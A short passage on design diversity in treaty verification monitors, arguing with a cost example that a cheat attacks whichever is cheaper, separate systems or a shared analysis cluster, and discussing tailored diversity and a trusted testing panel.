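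Defenders of the reactor attributes can reply that differences help even against a deliberate cheat, who must defeat two different systems instead of the same system twice. Littlewood and Strigini support part of this reply. Security engineers' frequent objection that anyone who can defeat one system can defeat its copy applies only to identical copies. Defeating different systems may take different skills, so the cheat would need more specialists, any of whom might report the scheme.

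The reply holds only while separate attacks remain the cheapest option. Let c_A and c_B be the costs of defeating each system separately, and let c_S be the cost of corrupting something they share. The cheat pays

min(c_A + c_B, c_S)

Suppose defeating two inspection systems separately takes 10 and 8 years of expert work, while corrupting the analysis cluster they share takes 6. A cheating party will attack the cluster. Replacing the second system with a very different one that takes 20 years to defeat raises the work needed for separate attacks from 18 years to 30, but the party can still cheat with 6 years of work. The extra diversity would matter if each system had its own cluster, because the minimum would then rise to 30 years.

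Littlewood and Strigini distinguish making two systems different from what they call tailored diversity, in which designers know each system's weaknesses and make each one strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. Tailored diversity aims to eliminate overlap, and in the table of monitors, only the row with no overlap protects against an informed cheat.

To tailor the layers, the parties must know which violations each layer has trouble detecting, but publishing a list would help a cheater. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides run the sensitive tests, using threat models agreed beforehand. The panel would keep the methods secret and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Any violation it found that both layers usually miss would show the designers what to fix. If it found none, the parties would still have to judge whether a rival government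 with more time and money would have found one.
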